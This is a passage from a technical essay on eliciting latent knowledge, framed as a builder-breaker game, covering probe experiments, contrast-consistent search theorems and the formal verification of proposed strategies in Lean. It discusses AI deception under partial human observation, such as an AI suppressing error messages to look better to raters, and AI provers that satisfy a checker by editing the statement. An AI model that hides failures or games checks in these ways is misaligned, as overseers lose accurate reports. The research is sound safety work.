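Other changes also reduced recovery. *Contrast-consistent search* looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, and needs labels only to decide which end of its scale means "true". On the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, it recovered 67% of the gap in the harder test when every question used the same wording, and −1% when the wording varied. The supervised method that did best overall fell only from 87% to 83%. Averaged over all the models, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% after training on Alice's easy questions but only 15% after training on all the questions, even though its intended advantage was that it could learn from unlabelled questions.

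The design also makes one part of ELK easier. The model learned from correct answers in Alice's prompts, so it had already learned to express the truth in human terms. A reporter for the SmartVault would have to translate the model's knowledge into human terms itself.

### When the detector reads the name

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's behaviour without being told what it looked like. They trained probes on every layer, recorded the outputs for Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new case lay from that normal range. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

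Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well just by noticing that the name had changed. Johnston and colleagues tested this with 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. They trained the detectors on four of the Alice-like names and tested them on twelve new names of each type. With the same detector and model, scores did not improve on any dataset except modular addition, and in many cases they fell a long way.

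The best detectors given only trusted examples averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Scores on arithmetic were often close to 1, but on Llama the average for every other subject was close to chance or below it. On some datasets Llama had never learned to answer differently for the Bob-like names, so low scores on those datasets are not evidence against the method.

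The best detector on Mistral spotted Bob about as well when he was right as when he was wrong, scoring 0.86 on questions where he and Alice would give the same answer and 0.84 where they would differ. Such a detector could flag cases for a closer look, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true.

### Training for a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a more recent strategy in terms of the same two reporters. The strategy trains a language model with evaluators of different quality and includes each evaluator's quality in the input. In deployment, the user asks for the answer that an "ideal" evaluator would approve. The training is meant to teach the model how answers should change as oversight improves, so that it continues the pattern beyond the best evaluator it trained with.

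ARC's breaker could reply that the model might learn to imagine a very capable human who has seen the same evidence. Such a model would give better answers than an ordinary human simulator but would still miss tampering that no human could detect. Redwood's diamond data would allow a fair test of this. The weaker evaluators could read one or two of the sensors, and the best could read all three. The experimenter would then ask for the ideal evaluator's answer on the fake positives, where all three sensors are wrong. A model that had only learned to combine more sensors would say that the diamond was safe.

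## Stating a strategy and its failure as theorems

If the builder and the breaker write their moves in a formal language, a computer can check the breaker's proof that a penalty fails for every large enough predictor.

### What a proof assistant accepts

A user gives a proof assistant such as Lean some definitions, a statement built from them, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

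The toy vault with three hidden bits takes only a few lines:

```lean
def diamond (a b c : Bool) : Bool := (a != b) != c
def camera (a b c t : Bool) : Bool := diamond a b c || t

theorem fits : ∀ a b c : Bool,
    camera a b c false = diamond a b c := by decide
theorem fails : ∃ a b c : Bool,
    camera a b c true ≠ diamond a b c := by decide
```

Here `a`, `b` and `c` are the hidden bits, `t` marks tampering, `||` means OR, and `!=` ("not equal") serves as XOR. The command `decide` has Lean check the cases. The theorem `fits` shows that the human simulator and the direct translator both match every label in the eight training states, where the camera is accurate. The theorem `fails` shows that the simulator is wrong in at least one tampered state. Together they make up the existence claim for this vault.

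The kernel doesn't protect against every kind of cheating. Lean accepts a file with a warning when a user writes `sorry` in place of a proof, and it treats any statement declared as an `axiom` as true. An AI can also satisfy the kernel by changing the statement it was asked to prove, as Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) warn in *FVSpec*, a benchmark for AI systems that write proofs. A checker for the builder-breaker game should therefore keep the statement where players can't edit it, reject `sorry`, and list the axioms behind each proof. Even then, the formal statement may not match what the players meant in English.

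### The two claims in logic

Let *W* be the class of worlds that the game allows. Each world *w* comes with a predictor, a human judge and a training distribution. Within a world, let *R* be the set of admissible reporters, *X* the set of inputs that can occur and whose answers the predictor knows, and *J(r)* the full training objective of reporter *r*, including any penalty. Call a reporter good if it is right on all of *X*. The breaker's claim is:

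*∃ w ∈ W, ∃ b ∈ R: J(b) ≤ J(g) for every good g ∈ R, and b(x) is wrong for some x ∈ X*

The builder's claim is the exact negation:

*∀ w ∈ W, ∀ b ∈ R: if b(x) is wrong for some x ∈ X, then J(g) < J(b) for some good g ∈ R*

The breaker makes an existence claim if *J* contains no penalty and a preference claim if it contains one. To state a learning claim, we would have to replace *b* with whatever network the optimiser produces, which is much harder to reason about. *W* should contain only worlds with at least one good reporter. Otherwise the breaker can pick a world where honesty is impossible, and the condition on "every good *g*" holds only because no good *g* exists.

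Exactly one of the two claims is true, but failing to prove one doesn't prove the other. The task therefore needs a rule for rounds in which no player proves either claim.

If *W* contains a single small world, a program can settle the question by trying every reporter on every input. But the toy vault has 65,536 possible reporters with *k* = 3 hidden bits, more than 4 billion with *k* = 4, and about 1.8 × 10^19 with *k* = 5. A proof can cover every *k* at once. When all the hidden bits are 0 and someone has tampered, the camera shows a diamond that isn't there, so the simulator is wrong for every *k*.

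The penalty on gates is a better example of what a proof adds. At *k* = 7 the human simulator had the smaller penalty, assuming it needs five gates. To confirm by brute force that no good reporter uses so few gates, a program would have to consider about 480 trillion ways of wiring up five two-input gates. The argument that an XOR of *k* bits needs at least *k* − 1 gates replaces that search, and it works for every *k*.

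It also defeats every version of the penalty that exempts the first *c* gates. The breaker's claim then has the form "for every *c* there is a world", and the breaker proves it by choosing *k* = max(*c*, 5) + 2, so that the penalty always counts one more gate for the translator than for the simulator.

### An objection that became a theorem

Contrast-consistent search, which Mallen and colleagues tried on Alice and Bob, is a training strategy that uses almost no labels, so it avoids most of the problems caused by human mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) justified it by arguing that truth obeys consistency rules that few other features inside a language model are likely to obey.

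For each yes-or-no question, a program writes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the model's internal values for both. It normalises the two groups separately, to remove the obvious difference between their endings. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, *p⁺* for the "Yes" text and *p⁻* for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

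*[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The other term pushes one of them towards 0, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything.

A breaker could object in English that many features besides truth behave like this. If the model represents what some character believes, then the character's "yes" rules out the character's "no" just as well. This sounds right, but it doesn't show how many such features there are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) answered with a theorem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any assignment *h* of 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no") to the questions, however absurd, some probe reproduces *h* and has the lowest possible loss.

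The proof constructs the probe by setting *p⁺* = *h* and *p⁻* = 1 − *h* for each question. The consistency term becomes *h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)), which is 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. Squares can't be negative, so no probe has a lower loss. With 100 questions, 2^100 different assignments achieve this minimum, and only one of them is correct on every question.

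Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved another theorem for probes with outputs in between. Given any probe and any assignment, they construct a new probe by subtracting both probabilities from 1 wherever the original probe's answer differs from the assignment. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term stays at 0.01, but the confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The theorem therefore uses a corrected loss that treats both ends alike. The new probe has exactly the same corrected loss as the original.

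A proof assistant would have rejected one line of the printed proof. The probe answers "yes" if the average of *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻* is above 0.5, and the proof assumes that subtracting this average from 1 always reverses the answer. But if the average is exactly 0.5, the answer stays "no", so the theorem as printed is false for a probe that gives every statement and its negation the same probability. Excluding averages of exactly 0.5 fixes the theorem without weakening the objection.

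The builder might try to do better by demanding more consistency. Suppose the training set contains *n* unrelated basic statements and every compound statement that "and", "or" and "not" can build from them, and the probe must obey all the rules of logic. All 2^*n* ways of assigning truth values to the basic statements still pass, since each one also settles the compound statements. Consistency therefore can't identify the true assignment, even though it rules out impossible ones. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate methods to have trouble telling a model's knowledge from the beliefs of simulated characters for much the same reason.

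### What the probes found in practice

These theorems prove only that bad probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training may never find them, or that a linear probe may be unable to express them. A linear probe can't produce every assignment when there are more questions than internal values.

So they planted features to see what training would find. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Clustering and principal component analysis, two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data, both learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" and did no better than chance on the reviews. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 random seeds, but many of its probes identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

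Real data doesn't look like that, so in another experiment a character called Alice gave an opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt's worked examples showed Alice refusing to label any text as being about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the consistency probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies but did well on other topics.

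The distractors didn't always work. A single mention of Alice's opinion was not enough to distract a model with additional training to follow instructions, so the researchers had to repeat it in different words. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the two standard methods mostly found the topic rather than the distractor words "Banana" and "Shed". It is also unclear whether the probes in the film experiment found a feature for Alice's belief, because a feature for "the two sentiment words in this prompt match" would give the same results.

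Still, I would not expect much from the consistency rule itself, and there is separate evidence against it.

Principal component analysis does not use consistency, yet its answers agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Contrast-consistent search also failed on Mallen and colleagues' varied wordings, as one would expect of a method that finds whatever stands out most.

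### When the human sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* contains a theorem about a more common training strategy, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI learns to score well under that model. In the theorem's setting, the people see only observations and have to guess what happened.

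Let *J* be the average true value of what an AI does, and *J_obs* the average value it appears to have, given what the human believes after seeing the observations. Let *E⁺* be the average amount by which the human overestimates the AI's attempts, and *E⁻* the average amount by which they underestimate them. Every misjudgement is one or the other, so

*E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J*

With unlimited comparisons and observations that depend only on the state, training favours the AI with the highest *J_obs*. If this AI is actually worse than a truly optimal one but looks better, its *J_obs − J* is larger, and so is its *E⁺ − E⁻*. Either it has increased overestimation, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, or it has reduced underestimation by sacrificing real value, which the paper calls *overjustification*.

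In one of the paper's examples, an AI has installed a graphics driver and can stop, try to install the CUDA package, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. The total value is 1 for stopping, 11 for a successful installation, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden failure. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time, and that a human who sees this log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The human then values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, although its true value is 3.

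| Choice | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case the AI should install the package and show any errors, but training favours hiding them, a failure called deceptive inflation, until the human's suspicion exceeds 5/6. In the second case the installation will probably fail and the AI should stop. But stopping looks so suspicious that training favours attempting the installation visibly to prove that nothing is hidden, a failure called overjustification. The researchers also trained reward models on a simulated human's choices, and in this example the AI's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

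The words "looks better" matter in the theorem, because the appendix restates it without the condition that excludes ties, and that version is false. In a simple counterexample, two plans produce the same video, but one keeps the diamond safe (worth 0) and the other lets a thief take it (worth −1). The human is certain that the diamond is safe, so both plans look worth 0. Choosing the theft isn't deceptive inflation, because it doesn't look better than keeping the diamond safe, and it isn't overjustification, because the human doesn't underestimate either plan. The main-text version is sound, but it doesn't apply to this tie, which is the situation in ARC's original SmartVault story.

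A builder could try to correct for the human's limited view by giving the learning system an exact model of the human's beliefs, but in the CUDA example this may not be enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the system can infer only a weighted average of the two rewards from the human's choices. A reward function with an enormous bonus for suppressing errors, and a matching deduction for not doing so, would produce the same feedback as the true one. In the experiments, the corrected system still hid errors in the first case. In the second it correctly stopped, which the researchers attributed to luck.

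### What exists in Lean

Anyone formalising such results can build on existing libraries. The largest described here is *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026), which has about 30,000 lines on statistical learning theory, the study of how far a model's performance on a sample can differ from its performance on the whole distribution. It contains no `sorry` and no added axioms. Humans planned the proofs and an AI agent wrote them, over roughly 500 hours of supervised work, and they had to supply assumptions that textbooks leave out. The main application is least-squares regression. For ELK, results of this kind could help a builder show that a reporter which matches the human's labels on a sample will also match them on similar cases, but they don't help with cases where the labels would be wrong.

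Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalises a classic theorem of decision theory. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy certain conditions, they choose as if maximising the average of some utility function. Li goes on to claim "mathematically rigorous safety guarantees" for AI, but the code printed in support of this doesn't provide them:

- The main result on learning rewards from human choices is an `axiom`, so Lean never checks it. It is also false as written. The code links a model's preferences to its utility function only by default, and a user can override the default. A model that prefers one gamble to another and has no other preferences can satisfy all the axiom's conditions and still violate its conclusion. Anyone who assumes the axiom can therefore prove anything, including 0 = 1.
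- The function that should construct a utility function from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.
- The safety condition requires that, for any gamble that risks catastrophe, there is some gamble the AI considers at least as good. The same gamble qualifies, so an AI that seeks out catastrophes would pass.
- The lemma on safe exploration only repeats a condition that the definition of a safe policy already includes.

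The condition that the AI should defer to human preferences is also reversed. None of these problems affects the decision-theory theorem, but a builder can't use the rest as evidence that a strategy is safe.

A formalised oversight protocol comes closer to the builder's claim. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge with limited time decides who is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the honest debater to win with high probability against every possible opponent, even one with unlimited computing time. The honest debater needs only moderate computation, and the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. They proved this for several settings. For human judges who don't always give the same answer, they also formalised the main theorem in Lean.

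The protocol defines the right answer as the result of a long computation that can consult human judgement. If the humans see only the camera's video, the honest debater may defend what they would conclude from it after long, careful thought. That conclusion is better than a hasty one, but a sophisticated human simulator could give the same answer. To apply the theorem to ELK, a builder would also have to show that the debaters' arguments can reveal facts that the humans can't see.

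### From tests to theorems

*FVSpec* offers a design for the tasks. It starts from property-based tests, in which a programmer states a rule, such as "this function's output is always sorted", and a program checks it on many random inputs. Dougherty and colleagues collected 7,413 distinct tests from public Python projects. For each test, a program extracts the function being tested and any local functions it depends on. An AI agent then rewrites the code in Lean and turns the rule into theorems, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. The agent revises the files using Lean's error messages until they compile or the budget runs out. This worked for 2,623 tests and produced 9,415 tasks, because many tests have several translations. In 41% of the tasks, the function is only a stub.

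The solver must replace each `sorry` with a proof or a disproof. A task is solved if the file compiles and no `sorry` remains, with partial credit for the share removed. Extra axioms don't automatically lower the score, but the benchmark records them for reviewers. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, solved an average of 70% of a sample of easy tasks and 49% of hard ones.

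The same design would suit the builder-breaker game. The builder's claim would be the theorem, a proof would win the round for the builder, and a disproof would win it for the breaker. Random tests could find easy counterexamples before anyone attempted a proof, but a claim could pass them and still be false. For example, the gate penalty would pass every test on vaults with up to five hidden bits but fail on vaults with seven.

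*FVSpec* also lets the agent leave undefined anything that nobody can program, such as a live database, and the theorem must hold however the database behaves. A breaker could treat the human judge in the same way. The human simulator matches every label whatever the judge is like, so this part of ARC's argument needs no model of human psychology. Dougherty and colleagues warn that the method can't express properties that depend on timing or memory. A breaker who wants to defeat a penalty on computing time therefore still has to specify how the human thinks, at least in enough detail to count the steps.

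## Checking that the formal version says what the English meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the players had in mind. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a small example. An AI system formalises "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying what kind of numbers these are. Lean treats 3 and 2 as whole numbers, for which division drops the remainder, and the AI ends up with a correct proof that 3/2 = 1.

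The same mistake would make a loss function useless. Suppose the toy vault has nine training states and a fooled human has mislabelled one of them, so the direct translator's average loss is 1/9. Whole-number division rounds both 1/9 and 8/9 down to 0, so every reporter that matched even one label would have a perfect loss.

The theorem `fails`, about the toy vault, has a subtler gap. It establishes that the human simulator is wrong in some tampered state. But under the rules of Christiano and colleagues, the breaker has to show that the model answered badly despite knowing better, and the theorem leaves that condition out. Lean still accepts the theorem because it is true as stated.

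### How translations go wrong

Yanahama and Sannai list five common ways a formal statement can differ from the English: a definition that differs from the intended one, a missing or extra assumption, a different goal, a quantifier with the wrong scope, and a default type that changes the meaning of an expression such as 3/2.

Some mismatches between the English and the formal version come from Lean's conventions. Every function in Lean must return something for every input, so Lean's mathematical library uses arbitrary "junk values" where a function would otherwise be undefined. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which AI agents formalised a lemma about two spaces, one with a smaller dimension than the other. The lemma was meant to allow the larger space to be infinite-dimensional, but the agents used a function that returns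 0 for the dimension of any such space, so the formal version silently excluded that case.

Division by zero also returns 0 in Lean. A builder might propose labeling only the cases that people are confident about, and the simulated people might not be confident about any. The training set is then empty, so the average loss is 0/0, and every reporter gets a perfect loss of 0.

A true theorem can also describe the wrong program. In one task that Dougherty and colleagues generated from Python tests, the original program keeps a collection of alerts, overwrites an alert when a new one has the same reference, and deletes alerts on request. The Lean version is a list that only grows, and its alerts have no content. The theorem is that adding a list of alerts to an empty collection gives back the same list. This translation scored 0.75 out of 1 on an automatic similarity measure, above the benchmark's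 median.

Human experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised and reviewed statements from 50 papers in a leading journal. AI audits then found mistakes in the formal versions of 11. In another seven, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it.

The English can also be at fault. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a large collection of problem statements in Lean, sorts errors by where they arise: in the translation, in an informal statement that lacks detail, or in an informal statement that is wrong. Of 291 corrected errors analyzed, at least 83% arose in translation. I expect a different mix in the builder-breaker game, where missing detail is probably the main problem because players seldom spell out a move in full.

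### What reviewers miss

AI systems can now do some of the work of comparing the English with the formal version. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 197 cases from 18 real Lean projects, many taken from before or after a change in the project's history. Each case pairs a mathematical claim in English with its Lean version and the definitions behind it, without the proofs. In 110 cases, the Lean version doesn't match the English.

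The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 83% of the cases correctly. Calling everything a mismatch would have scored 56%. The model missed 19% of the mismatches, and 12% of the mismatches it reported were false. With a more detailed prompt, it missed only 7%, but 28% of those it reported were false. Another OpenAI model proposed the labels, and a person settled only the cases that model could not label confidently, so these figures may partly reflect agreement between related models.

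The most common mismatch was in the conditions under which a claim applies. For example, one theorem was about a random process whose next step is zero on average, given the past. The Lean version also required the past to determine the next step. A step that is known in advance and zero on average must be zero, so the formal theorem covered only processes that never move.

An AI reviewer can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported a mismatch, but it had dismissed the actual mismatch with a false claim about algebra and objected to something else. A builder-breaker task that asks the reviewer only for "match" or "mismatch" would not detect this error.

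For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), experts linked each phrase of 460 statements to the corresponding Lean code and labelled every link faithful or unfaithful. The right label often depends on the surrounding text. If a textbook says early on that **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers, a Lean version for complex numbers alone is unfaithful, but nobody could tell that from the theorem by itself. The researchers therefore made a companion set of 146 items without the surrounding text. In 85 of these the right label is *undecidable*, because the Lean version is faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another.

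GPT-6 Astra, the best model at finding defects, was about 93% accurate at judging whole statements when it had the surrounding text. But it found every defect in only 34% of defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A statement may therefore still be defective after someone repairs the defect a reviewer found, so it is worth asking for another review.

The model identified only 28% of the undecidable items as undecidable. When the researchers supplied text that fixed one reading or the other, it got both versions right 97% of the time. So it could apply a stated reading but rarely detected that the text left the reading open. This is the more worrying result for the builder-breaker game, because a strategy in English usually has several readings.

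Repeated self-review doesn't solve the problem either. While building their library of learning theory, Zhang and colleagues found three false statements that an AI agent had missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which can work for a curve that only falls but not for one that rises and falls. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in place of a proof and proposing ever more drastic rewrites. People found the underlying problem by constructing counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues recommend having a person review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, looking for counterexamples to any non-trivial inequality, and rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

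Programs can do part of this checking. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines AI review with two mechanical checks. One evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. The other replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. On a set of formulas that included planted errors, 4.8% of the statements the method accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for a single AI judge. However, the method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, while the judge flagged 18%. That trade-off seems reasonable for a builder-breaker task, because somebody writes the task once and many players then rely on it.

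A person still has to read the definitions. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program that picks out the declarations that can affect a theorem's meaning and skips those that matter only to its proof. For one theorem about Brownian motion, it cut the number of declarations to review from 227 to 14. But in a cryptography project that was mostly definitions, it removed only 27% of the declarations on average. A builder-breaker task is also mostly definitions (the world, the judge, the loss, the admissible reporters), so a reviewer should expect to read most of the formal version.

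### Bad encoding or real flaw?

When a checker reports a counterexample, the fault may be in the strategy or in its formal version. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, faced this problem with consensus protocols, which are rules that let several computers agree on an order of commands even if some of the computers fail. Their AI agent writes a protocol in Lean and tries to prove that clients always see results consistent with a single order. If the proof stalls, the agent may look for a counterexample.

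When the agent finds a problem, it checks whether the Lean version misdescribes the protocol or the protocol itself is flawed, with human review where needed. If the Lean version is wrong, the agent corrects it and leaves the protocol alone. If the protocol is wrong, the agent revises it and then updates the Lean version. It then attempts the proof again in either case.

This work uncovered four previously unreported flaws in existing protocols. In one, a client writes the value 7, and a computer returns 7 to a reader. The next reader queries the leader, which is still waiting for confirmations, and gets no value. Another flaw is harder to classify. When a client's request times out, the client sends it again under a new identifier, and the system may carry out both. The computers agree on the order of the two requests, so the result is an error only if the client meant them as one write.

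The same triage works for a reporter, such as the random-seed reporter that the Alignment Research Center used against rewards for varied answers. In the toy vault, a checker would find that this reporter fits every training label, earns the same reward as the direct translator, and is wrong in four tampered states. Someone should then check two places for a bad encoding before awarding the round to the breaker.

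In the original version of the vault, the predictor can ignore the diamond once somebody has tampered, so none of the reporter's four errors counts. This is a flaw in the encoding, and the extra sensor fixes it. The reporter is now wrong in 8 of the 16 tampered states, and in 4 of those the correct forecast depends on the diamond, so the counterexample still holds.

The other is the reward for "varied answers", which could mean answers that are hard to predict or answers that change when the predictor's state changes. The formula in the vault measures how evenly the answers split between "yes" and "no", which fits the first meaning. If the builder meant the first, the flaw is real and the builder needs a new strategy. If the builder meant the second, the formula is a bad encoding, and the direct translator wins under a corrected one. If the builder had never decided, the counterexample is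 undecidable in Feng and colleagues' sense, and the builder has to choose a meaning before the round can go on.

The same change to the formula could be a correction or a new move, depending only on what the builder originally meant. A builder who could blame every defeat on a bad encoding would never lose, so the builder should record the intended meaning, with an example or two, before the breaker moves.

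The formal statement needs the same protection from both players, so that neither can win by changing it. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, provides this by fixing answers and definitions in advance wherever possible. Fixing the statement early also makes a later result more convincing. For example, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, when mathematicians announced a counterexample. A formal proof confirmed that the counterexample disproved that statement.

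### Four checks for a builder-breaker task

People who write formal specifications for software test them in two directions. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) keeps a specification only if it accepts every correct example and no test shows it accepting a wrong one. Both directions are needed because, as *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out, a verifier will pass an empty specification, which allows any output. Asking a model to check its own work isn't enough either, since a model in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) approved 49 of the 191 incorrect specifications it had written. A builder-breaker task needs tests in both directions and two further checks.

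*A strategy known to fail must fail.* The obvious strategy to test is training a reporter only on human labels. In the toy vault, the checker should find that the human simulator matches every label but is wrong in some tampered states. This test would expose a vault whose programmer forgot to let tampering affect the camera, because the simulator would then be right in every state. It would not have caught the vault's first flaw, because the strategy did fail there, but for a reason that ARC's rules don't count.

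*An honest reporter must pass.* The direct translator is right in all 16 states of the original vault, so the vault passes this test. The test should also include a strategy that should work, such as training on the true answer in every state. With that training, only the direct translator has no errors, so a checker that still gives the round to the breaker is broken.

This check would have missed the flaw too, unless the tester had also tried a predictor that looks for tampering first and ignores the diamond if it finds any. An honest reporter attached to that predictor has no information about the diamond after tampering, so whichever answer it gives in those eight states, it will be wrong in four. That failure would have revealed that the vault task required information the predictor might not have.

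A formal statement must exclude trivial cases, or it can become empty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an earlier version of a competition problem that assumed an infinite word did not repeat with period 0. Every infinite word does, because shifting it by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so the assumptions were contradictory and anything could be proved from them.

Clason and colleagues guard against this with a program that requires two examples for every statement, one where the assumptions hold and one where they fail. For a textbook theorem about recovering a signal from noisy measurements, an AI agent supplied a case in which the measurement always returns zero. Nobody noticed a problem until the researchers started requiring non-trivial cases. This was the only theorem for which the agents could find no better example because, according to a review, its assumption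 could hold only in degenerate cases.

For the vault, the corresponding task is to find a state in which the simulator is wrong *and* the correct forecast depends on the diamond. In Lean, with `!a` flipping the first hidden bit and therefore the diamond bit, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem knew_better : ∃ a b c : Bool,
    camera a b c true ≠ diamond a b c ∧
    camera a b c true ≠ camera (!a) b c true := by decide
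```

Lean rejects the proof because a tampered camera shows a diamond both before and after the flip. This check would have caught the flaw immediately. The statement becomes true if the last line also allows a change in the extra sensor. A task can exclude other trivial worlds in the same way. The Alignment Research Center expects ELK to be hardest when the predictor's concepts differ severely from the human's. A vault with a single hidden bit has no such difference, because that bit already records whether the diamond is there.

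*Two independent formalisations should agree.* Clason and colleagues could compare their definition of a generalised inverse with one from another library. The inverses given by both definitions satisfy the same four equations, which only one object can satisfy, so the definitions agree wherever both apply. Builder-breaker tasks rarely have such a test, but two people can formalise the same English separately, and a program can check whether the two versions give the same verdict on every small world.

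Suppose one of them counts a fact as known if the predictor's inputs determine it, as Friedl and colleagues do, and the other requires the correct forecast to change when the fact changes. In the original vault, the breaker wins under the first definition and loses under the second, so the comparison would have exposed the flaw. With the extra sensor, the breaker wins under both, although the definitions still disagree about eight states. But if both people had chosen Friedl and colleagues' definition, their results for the original vault would have matched, and the comparison would not have exposed the flaw.

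Two runs of one AI model are a poor substitute for two people. When Feng and colleagues ran each of their models three times, on average nearly two-thirds of the defects went undetected in all three runs.

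## Scoring an AI system that plays builder or breaker

After people check the formal version of a task, they can give it to an AI system and count how often the system wins. Nobody appears to have published a benchmark that does this for the builder-breaker game, with either executable or formal counterexamples. The closest work is on programming contests and mathematics.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 programs that people submitted to programming contests, each with a subtle mistake. A language model has to write code that prints an input on which the program fails. A script checks that the input obeys the contest's rules, and the checker then runs the faulty program and a correct one on it. The counterexample counts if their outputs differ. Scoring needs no expert judge or list of accepted answers.

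### The breaker's task

A breaker's task for ELK could work the same way, with the direct translator in place of the correct program. The AI system would receive:

- a training strategy in English, with a note on its intended meaning and code for its loss, penalty and data
- the rules for admissible worlds and reporters, including what a reporter may read
- the public part of the checker, and a budget of time and computation

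It would submit a file defining a world (its states, sensors, predictor, human judge and training distribution), a bad reporter, one state where that reporter answers wrongly, and the claim it wants credit for. If the claim covers more cases than a program can search, the system must also submit a Lean proof. The checker then has five jobs:

1. Reject any file that breaks the size limits or lets the reporter read a forbidden variable.
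2. Run the direct translator, to confirm that an honest answer is possible in this world.
3. Run the bad reporter on the named state, confirm that it is wrong, and flip the fact in question to see whether the correct forecast changes.
4. Compare the bad reporter's full objective with the lowest that any good reporter can reach, by search or by checking the proof.
5. For a learning claim, train reporters from 20 random seeds.

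Checking is easier in REFUTE because the contest fixes the problem and the model supplies only an input. Here the breaker supplies a whole world, including the human in it, so there are many more ways to cheat. Sinha and colleagues also found cases similar to the reporter whose answer in 2022 is "banana". In 21 of the submissions they considered, the programmer had deliberately planted code that failed only when one unlikely number appeared in the input. A human expert removed these.

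In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose a counterexample to a mathematical statement and then prove in Lean that a counterexample exists. Lean checks the proof, but the proof may use a different counterexample from the one the model proposed. An ELK checker can avoid this by stating the theorem about the specific world that was submitted.

### What a counterexample is worth

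Suppose a task set has four strategies for the toy vault. For each strategy, the breaker earns 2 points for an existence claim, another 8 for a preference claim that is more than a tie, and another 5 for a learning claim if at least half of the 20 trained reporters are bad.

The checker tries every submitted reporter against every strategy and awards credit once per strategy, for the best result. Breaker A submits the human simulator and four worlds, with *k* = 7, 8, 9 and 10 hidden bits. Breaker B submits one world with *k* = 12, in which 10% of the training states have a tampered camera and a safe diamond. B submits two reporters for this world, the simulator and the hurried reporter, which answers "yes" as soon as it detects tampering. Both breakers use the vault with the extra sensor, and neither makes a learning claim.

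| Strategy | Breaker A | Breaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty on every gate | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty on gates after the first ten | 2 | 10 |
| Penalty on time, with the finished forecast withheld | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 32 |

At *k* = 12 the translator needs 11 gates and the simulator needs 5, so the translator gets a larger penalty even when ten gates are exempt. The hurried reporter takes 10.9 steps on average and the translator takes 11. B's single world therefore scores twice as much as A's four, which all use the same idea.

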